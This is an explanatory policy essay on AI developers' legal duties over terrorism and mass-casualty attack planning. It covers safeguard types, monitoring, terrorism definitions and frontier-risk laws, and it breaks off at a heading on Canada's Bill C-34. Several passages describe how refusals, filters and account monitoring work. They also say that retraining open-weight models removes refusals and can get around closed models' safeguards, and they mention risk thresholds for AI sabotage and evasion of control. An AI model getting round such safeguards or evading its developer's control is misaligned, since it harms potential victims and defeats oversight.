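# Should AI developers bear heightened responsibility for terrorism and mass-casualty planning?

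## What developers control and what they could be made to do

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train large models and offer them to the public as chatbots. Some people planning violence have used these chatbots. Governments, courts and the companies disagree about what a developer owes to people its users might hurt.

In the simplest case, a user asks a chatbot for help choosing targets, timing, methods or materials for a violent attack. The chatbot helps or declines. The company's software may flag the conversation, and an employee may read it and close the account. Some weeks later, the user attacks someone. A court, or a legislature writing rules in advance, has to decide what the developer owed the victims at each of these points.

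In *AI is already helping people plan mass shootings*, the legal scholar Lior (2026) asks whether American law requires a company that sees warning signs to alert the authorities, and whether doing nothing would be negligence. Both questions arise from real cases, including the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada, whose perpetrator OpenAI had already suspended, and the Florida State University shooting, whose accused gunman had allegedly consulted ChatGPT. The answers depend a good deal on what a developer can see and stop.

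### Who stands between a model and its user

Up to three kinds of company handle a user's conversation with an AI model. The developer trains the model. A product builder puts it inside an application, such as a tutoring app or a customer-service assistant. A host runs the model on its servers and sells access to it, as Microsoft, Amazon and Google do. One company can fill several roles. The developers of ChatGPT and Claude, for example, also build the product and deal with the user directly.

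When different companies fill these roles, each has different information. *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, from the software industry trade group BSA, argues that a developer can describe how it trained a model but generally cannot see how another firm customises or uses it, while the firm using it usually knows little about the training. BSA concludes that the law should match each company's duties to its role. Its members have an interest in narrow duties, but Microsoft's terms support the factual claim. When Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models, it does not make prompts or answers available to OpenAI. Microsoft runs the filters, uses software to look for patterns of abuse, and has authorised employees read flagged samples. Some customers can get approval to switch off the human review, although automated review may continue. OpenAI might therefore never learn of an attack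 planned through a product built this way.

That arrangement is a commercial choice, and Anthropic made a different one in 2026. It released its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models on condition that business customers let it keep their data for 30 days. The condition applied on every platform, including Amazon's cloud, where InfoQ (2026) reported that the data of customers who accepted would leave Amazon's security boundary. Anthropic's reason was that some misuse shows up only across many requests. The company expected the rule to be unpopular and to threaten its business, "especially if competitors do not follow", according to a risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

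OpenAI did not follow Anthropic in requiring data retention. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system in which software looks for patterns across a customer's conversations and passes OpenAI only the category and severity of an alert. Banks, healthcare providers and law firms said they could not adopt Anthropic's models on its terms, and Anthropic dropped the requirement less than three months after launch, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Its replacement, described in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, lets customers keep the records in their own cloud storage. Alerts go to the customer's staff, and no review by Anthropic employees is required.

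So how much a developer can see of what its users do depends partly on its contracts, and competition for business customers pushes it to see less. But Axios noted that OpenAI's zero-retention controls do not cover its free and individual subscription plans. A lone member of the public would normally use one of those plans, and the developer can still see conversations on them.

The developer of an open-weight model cannot see how people use it. The developer publishes the model as a file that anyone with enough computing power can run and alter, and nobody can recall it. People who run the file don't need an account that the developer could close, and they can leave out any filters and retrain the model so that it stops refusing harmful requests. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that works on AI practice, says that a provider that keeps its model behind its own service can monitor use and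 respond quickly to abuse. It adds that outside businesses can sometimes retrain these closed models too and get past the safety measures. An open-weight model may also reach users through a host, which can monitor its own customers even though the developer cannot.

### The three kinds of safeguard

A safeguard is anything that stops a model from helping with harm. Developers rely mainly on three.

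Trained refusal is part of the model itself. During training, people or other AI systems rate the model's answers, and the developer uses those ratings to teach it to decline harmful requests. OpenAI said in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that it trains ChatGPT to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully enable violence. It also wants ChatGPT to answer factual, historical and educational questions about violence, without operational detail. The model has to make that distinction from the text it is given, and a novelist or a security researcher may use the same words as an attacker. Researchers working on Google's Gemini models wrote in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) that such training is the first line of defence but is not yet robust enough to prevent all misuse.

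Filters are separate programs, usually called classifiers, that score a request before the model answers it or an answer before the user sees it. The Gemini researchers say filters are now standard for the most capable models, but that those that read text can add considerable delay and computation. An alternative that uses less computation reads signals from inside the model as it runs. A filter catches only what its developer built it to catch. xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, described filters for queries about weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, in a passage reproduced in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Going by that description, only the model's training to refuse would guard against a request for help planning an attack with an ordinary firearm.

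Account monitoring covers a longer span, so it can detect concerning patterns across messages that look harmless individually. OpenAI says its process starts with automated detection across its services. Trained staff then read a flagged conversation in context and dismiss it, ban the user or escalate the case. The company investigates a small number of cases further using structured criteria, and it notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. A ban can extend to the same person's other accounts.

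Developers monitor so many accounts that they can give each case only limited human attention. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. It received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, about one for every ten appeals. These figures cover all violations, including use from countries that Anthropic does not serve, so they can't be used to work out an error rate for suspected violence. But they do show how much sorting a developer would have to do before making any decision about a dangerous user.

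Because each method fails in its own way, developers combine them, a practice that the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) calls defence-in-depth. A model keeps its trained refusals wherever it is run, until someone removes them, but filters and monitoring depend on whoever operates the service.

### Duties from weakest to strictest

Developers' duties could range from voluntary rules they write for themselves to strict liability, which would hold them legally responsible for harm whatever precautions they took.

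| Duty | Who enforces it | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own usage policy | The company | Before harm |
| Reasonable care (negligence) | Courts, when victims sue | After harm |
| Mandatory risk testing and publication | A regulator or attorney general | Before harm, largely before release |
| Mandatory mitigation | A regulator, sometimes with power to block a model | Before harm |
| Monitoring of users | A regulator | Before harm, while people use the model |
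| Reporting to police | A regulator, or a court if the company stayed silent | Before harm, once a warning sign appears |
| Strict liability | Courts, when victims sue | After harm |

Heightened responsibility means any duty on this list above reasonable care. Anyone who argues for it needs to say which duty they mean, because a good argument for publishing test results may not support requiring reports to the police. The order is rough, since a legislature can combine several duties and monitoring may burden users more than the company.

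OpenAI prohibits the use of its services for terrorism, violence and weapons development. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists penalties ranging from warnings to loss of access, which users can appeal. The company writes the rules, decides whether users have broken them, and can change the rules or its decisions at any time, while victims' families have no say.

Under a reasonable care standard, developers are negligent if they fail to take precautions that a reasonably prudent person would have taken. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) explains that courts weigh how foreseeable the harm was, how grave it could be and how burdensome the missing safeguard would have been. The standard therefore already requires more care to prevent mass deaths than to prevent minor harms. It is weak for victims because they must prove what the company failed to do, and they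 can do so only after someone has been hurt. Part of the AI LEAD Act, a US Senate bill, uses this standard. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), a hostile account, reported that the bill would class AI systems as products and make developers liable when a lack of reasonable care causes harm.

**Testing and publication.** Testing and publication are the first heightened step, and American states have already taken it. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy naming the severe risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a set level. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that the approach spread that summer, when the California senator behind the vetoed safety bill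 SB 1047 proposed transparency rules and whistleblower protections. AI Frontiers reported that New York's bill, as it then stood, would have let the attorney general seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The same article warned of "accountability theatre", in which companies produce paperwork instead of safety.

A mitigation duty requires the developer to reduce the danger as well as describe it. The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) would require chatbot operators to take adequate measures to mitigate the risk that the chatbot gives users harmful content, including content that instructs or trains someone for an act of terrorism or violent extremism. The duty falls on whoever operates the chatbot, so a product builder could owe it instead of the developer. A new Digital Safety Commission would issue orders and penalties. An operator could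 plead due diligence, so the duty falls well short of strict liability. None of this is in force. Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, wrote in November that committee hearings were about to begin and that the commission did not yet exist.

Some American proposals would let the federal government block a model's release. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that combined this power with a duty of care and would have overridden state AI laws. By early December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious bills that would let the government block dangerous models while leaving stronger state laws in place. None of the three is law. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

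**Monitoring.** A monitoring duty would require a company to keep looking for dangerous users after release. Canada's Bill C-34 does not impose this duty, and one of its sections is headed "Proactive search of content not required". Companies currently monitor by choice. OpenAI, for example, keeps abuse-monitoring logs of business traffic for up to 30 days by default and lets approved customers exclude their content. Lior warns that if knowledge of a threat triggers a legal duty, companies may monitor less to avoid learning of threats. A duty to report without a duty to monitor would reward companies for doing so.

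**Reporting to police.** US law already requires AI companies to report one kind of material, apparent child sexual abuse imagery, and OpenAI keeps flagged images for review even for customers whose data it otherwise doesn't retain. This reporting requirement is an imperfect model for attack planning. Of the 15,079 child-safety reports that Anthropic filed in the first half of 2026, 12,614 came from hash matching, which compares a file against a list of known images. No such list exists for conversations about violence, so someone has to judge what the user means.

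Bill C-34 is milder. According to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, it would require operators to describe any protocol for escalating serious risks to the police and publish how often they use it. Lior would go further, proposing a narrow duty to warn that applies only after a system has flagged a user and a human has reviewed the case.

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for certain harms however careful it was. The usual examples are defective consumer products and inherently dangerous work such as blasting with dynamite. Victims don't have to prove carelessness, which matters when the evidence is inside a company's systems. A Rhode Island bill discussed by AI Frontiers came close to this standard. It would have let injured people who had never used the model sue its developer, even if the developer had been careful, as long as the AI's conduct would have counted as negligent or intentional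 in a human. By contrast, a California proposal, SB 813, offered developers protection from liability claims if they met third-party standards.

Only some of these measures are workable for open-weight models. Once the weights are public, the developer cannot monitor the people running the model or report them to the police, so a law requiring either would in practice bind only services that host the model. The developer can still test the model and mitigate risks before release, and can still be held liable after an attack, provided that victims can establish which model the attacker used.

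## What counts as terrorism or mass-casualty planning

A law that sets a stricter duty for attack planning has to define attack planning. Lawmakers and companies have used three criteria: the attacker's motive, the number of people the attack would kill, and the weapon. These criteria often conflict. In July 2024 a teenager with a knife murdered three girls in Southport, England, and tried to murder others. Prosecutors found no evidence that he wanted to advance a political, religious, racial or ideological cause, so the judge had to accept that the murders were not terrorism. The judge still called the attacker's culpability "equivalent in its seriousness to terrorist murders" and sentenced him to 52 years. In *Independent Review on Classification of Extreme Violence Used in Southport Attack*, Hall (2025), the UK's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, considered whether the case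 should change the definition of terrorism and thought it should not.

British law uses motive to distinguish terrorism from other violence. Motive also defines violent extremism, the support for or use of violence in service of an ideology. A motive test can cover an attack on one person. In October 2026, British police charged a man with preparing terrorist acts, including against the party leader Nigel Farage. He was already accused of murdering a former politician (Said-Moorhouse, 2026, *Man accused of murdering UK politician charged with preparing terror acts*). The charge is unproven, but it shows that a terrorism case need not involve mass casualties. A test based on scale would include the Southport attack, which a motive test leaves out, but would exclude most assassinations.

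A means test classifies a plan by the type of weapon, such as CBRN, explosives, firearms or vehicles. AI developers mostly sort risks this way. *Closing the Gap* (Heath, 2026) compared the frontier safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and found that none treats terrorism and violent extremism as a distinct risk area, although OpenAI's mentions terrorists as possible users of CBRN weapons. Sorting by weapon is practical for developers because the weapon often appears in the user's request, while the motive and the likely death toll often don't. But a list of dangerous weapons would either leave out ordinary objects such as cars and kitchen knives, or include them and flag an enormous number of harmless questions.

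### The British, American and European definitions

Section 1 of the UK's *Terrorism Act 2000* (2000) has three requirements, and an act or threat must normally meet all of them:

- **Serious action.** It involves serious violence against a person or serious damage to property, endangers someone else's life, creates a serious risk to public health or safety, or aims to disrupt an electronic system seriously.
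- **A public target.** The person intends to influence a government or an international governmental organisation, or to intimidate the public or a section of it.
- **A cause.** The person acts to advance a political, religious, racial or ideological cause.

If the action involves firearms or explosives, prosecutors don't have to show that it had a public target. This exception lets the law cover the assassination of a prominent individual.

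The cause requirement decided the Southport case. Hall explains that the cause must exist before the attack, and that the attacker must have an aim other than the violence itself. The cause doesn't have to be coherent or be the attacker's only reason. Courts can also infer that there was one. In 2018, a man drove into pedestrians and cyclists outside Parliament and didn't explain why. The judge concluded from the location and his copying of earlier attacks that he had a terrorist purpose, though she didn't say which cause he was advancing.

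American federal law does not require that terrorism advance a cause. Section 2331 of GovInfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* defines domestic terrorism as criminal acts dangerous to human life that "appear to be intended" to intimidate or coerce a civilian population, influence government policy by intimidation or coercion, or affect a government's conduct by mass destruction, assassination or kidnapping. International terrorism has the same aims, but it happens mainly outside the United States or crosses borders, and it includes "violent acts" as well as dangerous ones. Because the definition says "appear to be intended", courts look at how the act appears from outside. The definition also has less legal effect than the British one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Domestic Terrorism* (2021), no federal provision expressly makes domestic terrorism a crime, so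 prosecutors charge the violence under other statutes.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2017/541* sets minimum rules that most member states must write into their own criminal law. Article 3 lists intentional acts, including attacks on life, hostage-taking, making or possessing weapons, and interfering with water or power supplies. A listed act becomes a terrorist offence if it could seriously damage a country or an international organisation and the person has one of three aims: seriously intimidating a population, unduly compelling a government or international organisation to act or refrain from acting, or seriously destabilising or destroying a country's fundamental political, constitutional, economic or social structures. Like the American statute, the directive does not require an ideological motive.

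The definitions also differ on property damage. In Britain, serious damage to property can be terrorism even if it puts nobody in danger. The American definition of domestic terrorism requires danger to human life. The European rule falls between them. Extensive destruction of infrastructure or other property counts if it is likely to endanger life or cause major economic loss, but interference with water or power supplies counts only if it endangers life. The campaign group Liberty wants Britain to move closer to the others. *What would a good definition of 'terrorism' look like?* (Tecca, 2026) proposes on its behalf that property damage should count only if it seriously threatens life, public health or safety, or national security, or if it involves arson, explosives or firearms.

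British law has the widest definition of terrorism in armed conflict. A jury convicted Mohammed Gul of spreading terrorist publications after he uploaded videos that included insurgents attacking coalition forces in Iraq and Afghanistan. He argued that a rebel group fighting an army in a civil war is not committing terrorism. In *R v Gul*, Neuberger and Judge (2013), writing for a unanimous UK Supreme Court, rejected this argument because the statute has no such exception and international law does not supply one. The EU directive leaves the activities of armed forces during armed conflict to the law of war, but it doesn't settle whether a rebel group counts as armed forces. The American statute has a separate definition of "act of war", which limits victims' lawsuits and includes fighting between "military forces of any origin". Since 2018, designated terrorist organisations have not counted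 as a "military force" under the statute.

### Planning and the conduct around it

Attack planning means choosing targets, timing, methods or materials for violence against people or infrastructure. Much of what worries people about extremists online does not fit this definition.

Praise and propaganda encourage violence without planning any, and many countries punish them separately. In September 2026 a court in England jailed a 24-year-old for eight years for sharing Islamic State beheading videos (Counter Terrorism Policing, *Man jailed for sharing violent terrorist videos*, 2026). His offences were disseminating terrorist publications and expressing support for a banned organisation. The CPS, which prosecutes crimes in England and Wales, lists encouragement, dissemination, training and possession for terrorist purposes as separate offences. The EU directive also separates public provocation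 from an attack. For provocation, it requires both an intent to incite and a resulting danger that someone will commit an offence. *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, from ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, draws a similar line by setting propaganda aside to study plots in which people used chatbots operationally.

Radicalisation is the process by which someone comes to accept violence for a cause. It may lead to planning, but someone can hold extreme views for years without choosing a target. Britain handles much of this through Prevent, a programme that takes referrals about people who might be drawn into terrorism. A referral is a reason to look more closely at someone, not evidence of a plan. Hall reports that Prevent received 6,921 referrals in the year to March 2024, of which 162 concerned possible school massacres, and that officials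 took on 19 of those 162 for support.

Violent fantasy and fiction are harder to separate from planning, because they can contain all the details of a plan. The difference is whether the person intends to carry it out, which the text may not show. Hall writes that many young people share terrible images and boast about what they will do, but only a tiny fraction take any real step towards violence. He says no algorithm can scan people's communications and tell an attacker from a fantasist. This is a problem for any developer whose duty depends on software recognising intent, although signs such as acquiring a weapon can make a fantasy look more like a plan.

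General knowledge is even further from planning. Asking how explosives work or how past attackers chose their targets doesn't involve choosing a target or method. Seeking such knowledge in order to attack can be preparation, however. Under the EU directive, downloading a bomb-making manual for a terrorist purpose can count as receiving training, while collecting the same material for academic research does not. British law is stricter about some documents. The Southport attacker was convicted of possessing an al-Qaeda manual without prosecutors having to prove any terrorist motive. Hall also accepts the police's point that using a terrorist group's technique no longer proves that someone shares its cause, because such manuals are now easy to find online.

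### Preparation and attempt

Under criminal law, people usually can't be punished for planning a crime until they attempt it, which requires going beyond preparation and starting to carry it out. Someone who has written a plan and bought a crossbow may still be preparing, while someone who walks towards a victim with the weapon loaded is probably attempting murder. The rule gives people a chance to change their minds and keeps courts from punishing thoughts, but police may have to wait until very late to act.

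Terrorism law lets prosecutors act before an attempt. Under Britain's Terrorism Act 2006, any preparatory conduct is a crime if the person intends to commit acts of terrorism, and a written plan is enough. But the 2006 Act uses the definition of terrorism in the Terrorism Act 2000, as the Home Office's circular *Terrorism Act 2006* (2006) explains, so prosecutors have to show that the person intended to advance a cause. EU law also applies before an attempt. A person who teaches himself from online material can be guilty of receiving training if he intends to contribute to a terrorist offence, even if no attack follows.

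These rules did not cover a lone planner without a cause. If two people agree to commit a massacre, they are guilty of conspiracy. Hall found in 2025 that one person making the same plan in private was committing no offence, even if police discovered careful handwritten notes for the killing. Typing the plan into a chatbot is similar, since no other person has agreed to it. A developer could therefore detect a serious plan that police could not yet prosecute, though police might find another offence, such as possessing an illegal weapon.

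Hall recommended that the government consider a new offence of planning a mass-casualty attack without a terrorist motive. It would cover "any conduct" in preparation for killing two or more people, according to the BBC's *New law needed for Southport-type attacks, says terror watchdog*. The government later said it would bring forward legislation. Hall acknowledged that his proposal carried a danger, because offences of this kind give police, prosecutors and juries great power to judge what someone intended. He said the need to prove a terrorist cause had been "some sort of safeguard" against convicting too widely.

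### Five hard cases

The table applies the three legal definitions, and tests based on scale and means, to five cases in which they can give different results. The results for means assume a list that covers CBRN weapons, explosives and firearms.

| Case | UK | US | EU | Scale | Means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School shooter with no ideology | No | Possibly, if he appears to want to intimidate civilians | Only if he aims to intimidate a population | Yes | Yes |
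| Online subculture pursuing violence for its own sake | No, unless the violence serves a wider cause | Depends on the apparent aim | Only with a listed aim | Depends on the plan | Depends on the weapon |
| Power-grid sabotage meant to kill nobody | Yes, if meant to pressure a government or intimidate the public for a cause | Only if dangerous to life | Possibly, if it endangers life or causes major economic loss | No | Only if it uses a listed weapon |
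| Insurgent against a dictatorship | Yes | Yes on its wording | Unclear during armed conflict | Depends on the attack | Usually |
| Lone attacker with a knife | Depends on the cause | Depends on the apparent aim | Depends on the aim | Depends on the plan | No |

School shootings are the clearest argument against relying on motive. Two students murdered 13 people at Columbine High School in Colorado in 1999, and their attack still inspires others. Hall expects most British imitators to fall outside terrorism law because they act on personal grievances or want to be famous, but the classification depends on the evidence. A teenager in Edinburgh, convicted of a terrorism offence in 2025, had come to school with an imitation gun and dressed in homage to one of the Columbine killers. If an attacker wants fame within an online group that shares a political aim, that wish can itself be evidence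 of a cause.

Online subcultures such as the 764 network are also hard to classify. Members of 764 commit violence and sexual exploitation, often involving children, and to an outsider the cruelty can look like the only purpose. British law does not count violence committed purely for its own sake as terrorism. But others have described the network as wanting to destroy modern society, which could be a political cause and would also fit the part of the European definition that covers destroying a country's social structures. Hall warns against assuming that gratuitous violence has no purpose, since Islamic State used it as a deliberate tactic. The definition could therefore cover some members of a network and not others.

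A saboteur who attacks the power grid might black out a region and cause enormous losses without intending to kill anyone. He might still meet the American definition of terrorism, which refers to acts dangerous to human life, because a long blackout can endanger people who depend on medical equipment. A duty limited to mass killing would cover his attack only if it were extended to attacks on infrastructure.

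The British definition of terrorism makes no exception for insurgents with a just cause. The Court of Appeal said in *R v F* that "terrorism is terrorism, whatever the motives of the perpetrators." A person planning to attack a dictator's soldiers is therefore in the same legal category as someone planning to bomb a market, although many people would see a moral difference. Tests based on scale or weapons don't capture that difference either.

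Most lists of weapons don't cover a lone attacker with a knife. British law even treats him differently from a gunman with the same cause, because only attacks with firearms or explosives count as terrorism without proof that they were meant to influence a government or intimidate the public. Hall calls that rule hard to justify. The Southport attack also makes it hard to argue that planning an attack with an ordinary weapon is too minor to count as mass-casualty planning.

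### The objection that terrorism is a political label

Governments disagree about who is a terrorist, and critics argue that a developer's duties should not depend on the answer. The UN has tried and failed to agree on a comprehensive definition. Neuberger and Judge write that delegations were divided over peoples' right to self-determination, the activities of armed forces and violence by states. A developer with users in most countries would have to pick one government's view or apply several that conflict.

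Where governments keep lists of banned organisations, an official's decision can change what counts as terrorism, and the official may get it wrong. Under the American statute, the Secretary of State can take an armed group out of the category of "military force" by designating it, without any change in how the group fights. In Britain, action for the benefit of a banned organisation counts as action for the purposes of terrorism. The UK banned Palestine Action, a protest group, for property damage, and Tecca wrote that no earlier ban had rested on that ground. She reported in March 2026 that the High Court had ruled the ban unlawful. These examples don't show that governments list groups only to serve their own interests.

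Broad definitions also give officials wide discretion over individuals. British prosecutors need the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions for most terrorism charges, and the Crown argued in Gul's case that this protected people whom the definition should not catch. Neuberger and Judge disliked the argument because Parliament would in effect be letting an unelected official decide what is criminal, and people would not know whether their actions were crimes. In *Defining Terrorism*, Greene (2017) argues that any single definition will be too broad because it has to cover every use. A developer applying an undefined term would have even more discretion than a prosecutor. Heath notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both refer to extremism in their published reports on model safety tests, but neither defines it there.

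One reply is to drop motive and define terrorism and mass-casualty planning by conduct, as planning to kill or seriously injure people or to destroy infrastructure they depend on. A reviewer would then not have to decide whether the user's politics amounted to a cause. Public bodies have the same difficulty. The inquiry into the Southport attack heard in October 2026 that councils need clearer guidance on people prone to violence, so that they aren't forced to decide whether someone is a potential terrorist (Merrick, 2026, *Southport inquiry hears call for clearer council guidance*). An employee reading a flagged chat usually knows less about the person than a council does.

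This reply works better for a new category of attack planning than for terrorism law itself. Hall argues that if Parliament removed the cause requirement from the existing definition of terrorism, gang extortion, football violence, domestic abuse and serial killing could all qualify. People who shared violent war footage might be prosecuted for encouraging terrorism. A separate category avoids these effects because it doesn't bring all of counter-terrorism law with it.

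Dropping motive from the definition still has drawbacks. Some arrangements for sharing intelligence between countries apply only to terrorism. Motive is also evidence, since a user's admiration for a group that has called for attacks on a particular kind of place can make an ambiguous question about that place more worrying. And a category limited to planning would leave out the propaganda and recruitment that Heath wants developers to treat as part of one terrorist threat. A developer could use signs of ideology to assess how dangerous someone is without including ideology in the definition, although reviewers might then become quicker to suspect people with unpopular views.

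### Why the number of victims is hard to use in advance

A death toll is usually more objective than a motive after an attack, but nobody knows the toll beforehand. It depends on the attacker's intent and capability, how quickly the police arrive, and luck. The Edinburgh teenager hoped for a massacre but carried a gun that couldn't fire. Another young man, Nicholas Prosper, planned a mass shooting at a school and murdered three members of his own family, so a count of the dead would put his crime in a different category from his plan.

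The user's intended death toll is an unreliable substitute, because a planner may never mention a number and a fantasist can type any number. A high threshold would also leave out many real attacks. Hall cites a count of 54 mass shootings in which the gunman left evidence of Columbine's influence. Together they killed almost 300 people, an average of between five and six each. A duty that began at ten expected deaths could miss a typical attack of this kind, and some AI statutes set the number much higher.

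Hall's proposed offence would apply to plans to kill two or more people. That makes the judgment easier, since prosecutors would only have to show that the person meant to kill more than one. But it would also cover a man planning to murder his former wife and her new partner, which few people would call a mass-casualty attack.

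## How laws and company rules classify attack planning now

Most existing rules divide dangerous uses of AI into two tiers. The upper tier is a short list of catastrophic risks, usually chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, large cyberattacks, and loss of human control over a model. Developers test for these before release and add safeguards when a model reaches a set level of capability. The lower tier is everything else a company forbids users to do. Planning an attack with a gun, a knife or a vehicle nearly always falls in the lower tier, however many people the attacker hopes to kill.

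### What the upper tier involves

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, covers four risks: cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. OpenAI has set three levels of capability for cyber offence and three for CBRN weapons. A model reaches the second CBRN level if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021 did. Before release, OpenAI runs tests that indicate whether a model may have reached a new level, and it may also bring in outside experts. If the remaining risk is too high, the company does not release the model until it has added enough safeguards.

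OpenAI also has an older, voluntary policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, which tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. The company still uses it. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

Neither list includes attack planning with ordinary weapons, and OpenAI's selection criteria may explain why. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company tracks a risk if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and instantaneous or irremediable. A mass shooting is plausible, and nobody can undo the deaths. But people planned shootings and bombings long before chatbots existed, so a company can argue that the danger is not net new. That argument depends on evidence about how much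 the model adds to what an attacker could already do.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, sets an even higher bar for catastrophe. It defines catastrophic risk as the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". A school massacre falls far short of that definition. Two of the policy's four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that could sabotage the people relying on them, and one concerns automated research. Anthropic wants to keep the policy focused on the risks it ranks highest, and it leaves other harms to its usage policy and its research on social effects. To comply with California's law, Anthropic published a separate framework that adds cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear weapons.

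### Terrorism as a prohibited use

Heath found in August 2026 that the leading developers' frameworks do not treat terrorism as a distinct risk area, and the OpenAI and Anthropic documents described above support that finding. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all ban terrorist uses, though Heath describes the wording as brief. Anthropic, for example, forbids customers to "incite, facilitate, or promote violent extremism, terrorism, or hateful behavior", or to give material support to people associated with it.

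Some developers also test for extremism, according to their system cards, the reports they publish on a model's capabilities and safety tests. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI measured extremism as one kind of disallowed content. Anthropic used extremism as a scenario when red teaming Mythos 5 and Fable 5, an exercise in which testers play the part of attackers. Heath found nothing similar in Google's card for Gemini 3.5 Flash. So a developer may well know how often its model helps an extremist. But because the frameworks don't include extremism as a risk area, they set no level at which a bad result would delay a release.

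Company rules treat conventional explosives inconsistently. Heath describes the labs as working on "CBRNE" risks, where the E stands for high-yield explosives, but in the current frameworks, none of OpenAI's four categories or Anthropic's four thresholds includes conventional bombs. Anthropic's usage policy bans help with explosives and improvised explosive devices in the same clause as help with CBRN weapons, yet only chemical and biological weapons have a threshold in its scaling policy that calls for stronger protections. Anthropic can still test for bomb-making and filter requests about it, but the scaling policy does not commit it to do so.

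Heath regards the missing category as a gap in governance. He consults as a red teamer for OpenAI and Anthropic and runs a company that turns red-teaming results into governance advice, so he knows the field and would also benefit from more testing. A Breaking Defense opinion article, *Overlooking the obvious* (2026), similarly argued that the American government and AI industry risk focusing on engineered plagues and nuclear bombs while missing the attacks terrorists are more likely to carry out.

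Independent testing has also been limited. Heath knew of only two public exercises focused on terrorism before the organisation Tech Against Terrorism announced a counter-terrorism benchmark in July 2026. Both were academic, and neither had been repeated. A developer setting a threshold for attack planning would have had few established tests to base it on.

### California, New York and the European Union

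California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan*, 2025). It requires large developers to publish a frontier safety framework and to release a summary of their risk assessments before deploying a powerful new model. According to Anthropic's endorsement of the bill, developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and can face fines for breaking the commitments in their frameworks.

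These duties concern "catastrophic risk", and the statute defines that term by both scale and means. On scale, the model must materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. On means, the model must do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- act without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
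- evade the control of its developer or user.

The law's requirement about means excludes more attacks than its casualty threshold does. Suppose a gunman kills 60 people after a chatbot helped him choose the place and time. The attack passes the threshold, but the law doesn't cover it because the gunman used no CBRN weapon and the law's reference to murder applies only when a model acts on its own. The definition also excludes information that people could find in much the same form without an AI model, which would rule out much ordinary planning advice.

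New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The legislature first passed a version with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul replaced that with a definition modelled on California's, which sets the threshold at more than 50. Complying with one law therefore gives a developer little additional reason to examine attack planning under the other.

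In the European Union, developers can sign a code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code specifies four systemic risks (CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation), but not terrorism. Signatories must also consider whether their models pose other systemic risks, including to public safety, so a developer could decide that mass-casualty planning is one of them. OpenAI's framework, which also serves as its public summary under the code, lists only the four specified risks. Its account of harmful manipulation covers influence campaigns and election interference, so it would not naturally extend to a chatbot that encourages one man to attack strangers.

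Of the institutions Heath compared, only the EU's AI Office has real enforcement power, since it can demand access to models and developers can face large fines. Older EU rules require platforms to remove terrorist content within an hour of an alert from the authorities, and Britain's Online Safety Act also requires platforms to remove it. Those rules mainly address material that people share with others, so they are a poor fit for planning advice that a chatbot gives to one user in private.

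### Federal proposals in the United States

The federal bill that names terrorism most directly, the proposed Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act, would impose no duties on developers, such as testing or changing a model. As Heath describes it, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence would consult the Department of Homeland Security and send Congress an assessment of terrorist uses of AI every year for six years. Those assessments might later justify such duties.

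Heath also found no mention of terrorism in the federal government's AI risk framework, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The US government can restrict exports of technology that could help terrorists, but he knew of no publicly documented case in which it had used that power on an AI model for that reason. It did temporarily impose export controls on Anthropic over Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, so export controls can be applied to AI models.

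The three proposals that would let the government block dangerous models, FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI, could cover attack planning if officials chose to test for it. But to block a model on those grounds, officials would have to conclude that help with an ordinary shooting made the whole model too dangerous to release, which seems unlikely while similar information is available elsewhere. The SAFE AI draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A court would have to decide whether answering a user's questions counts as an action against the people he later shoots.

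### Canada's Bill C-34

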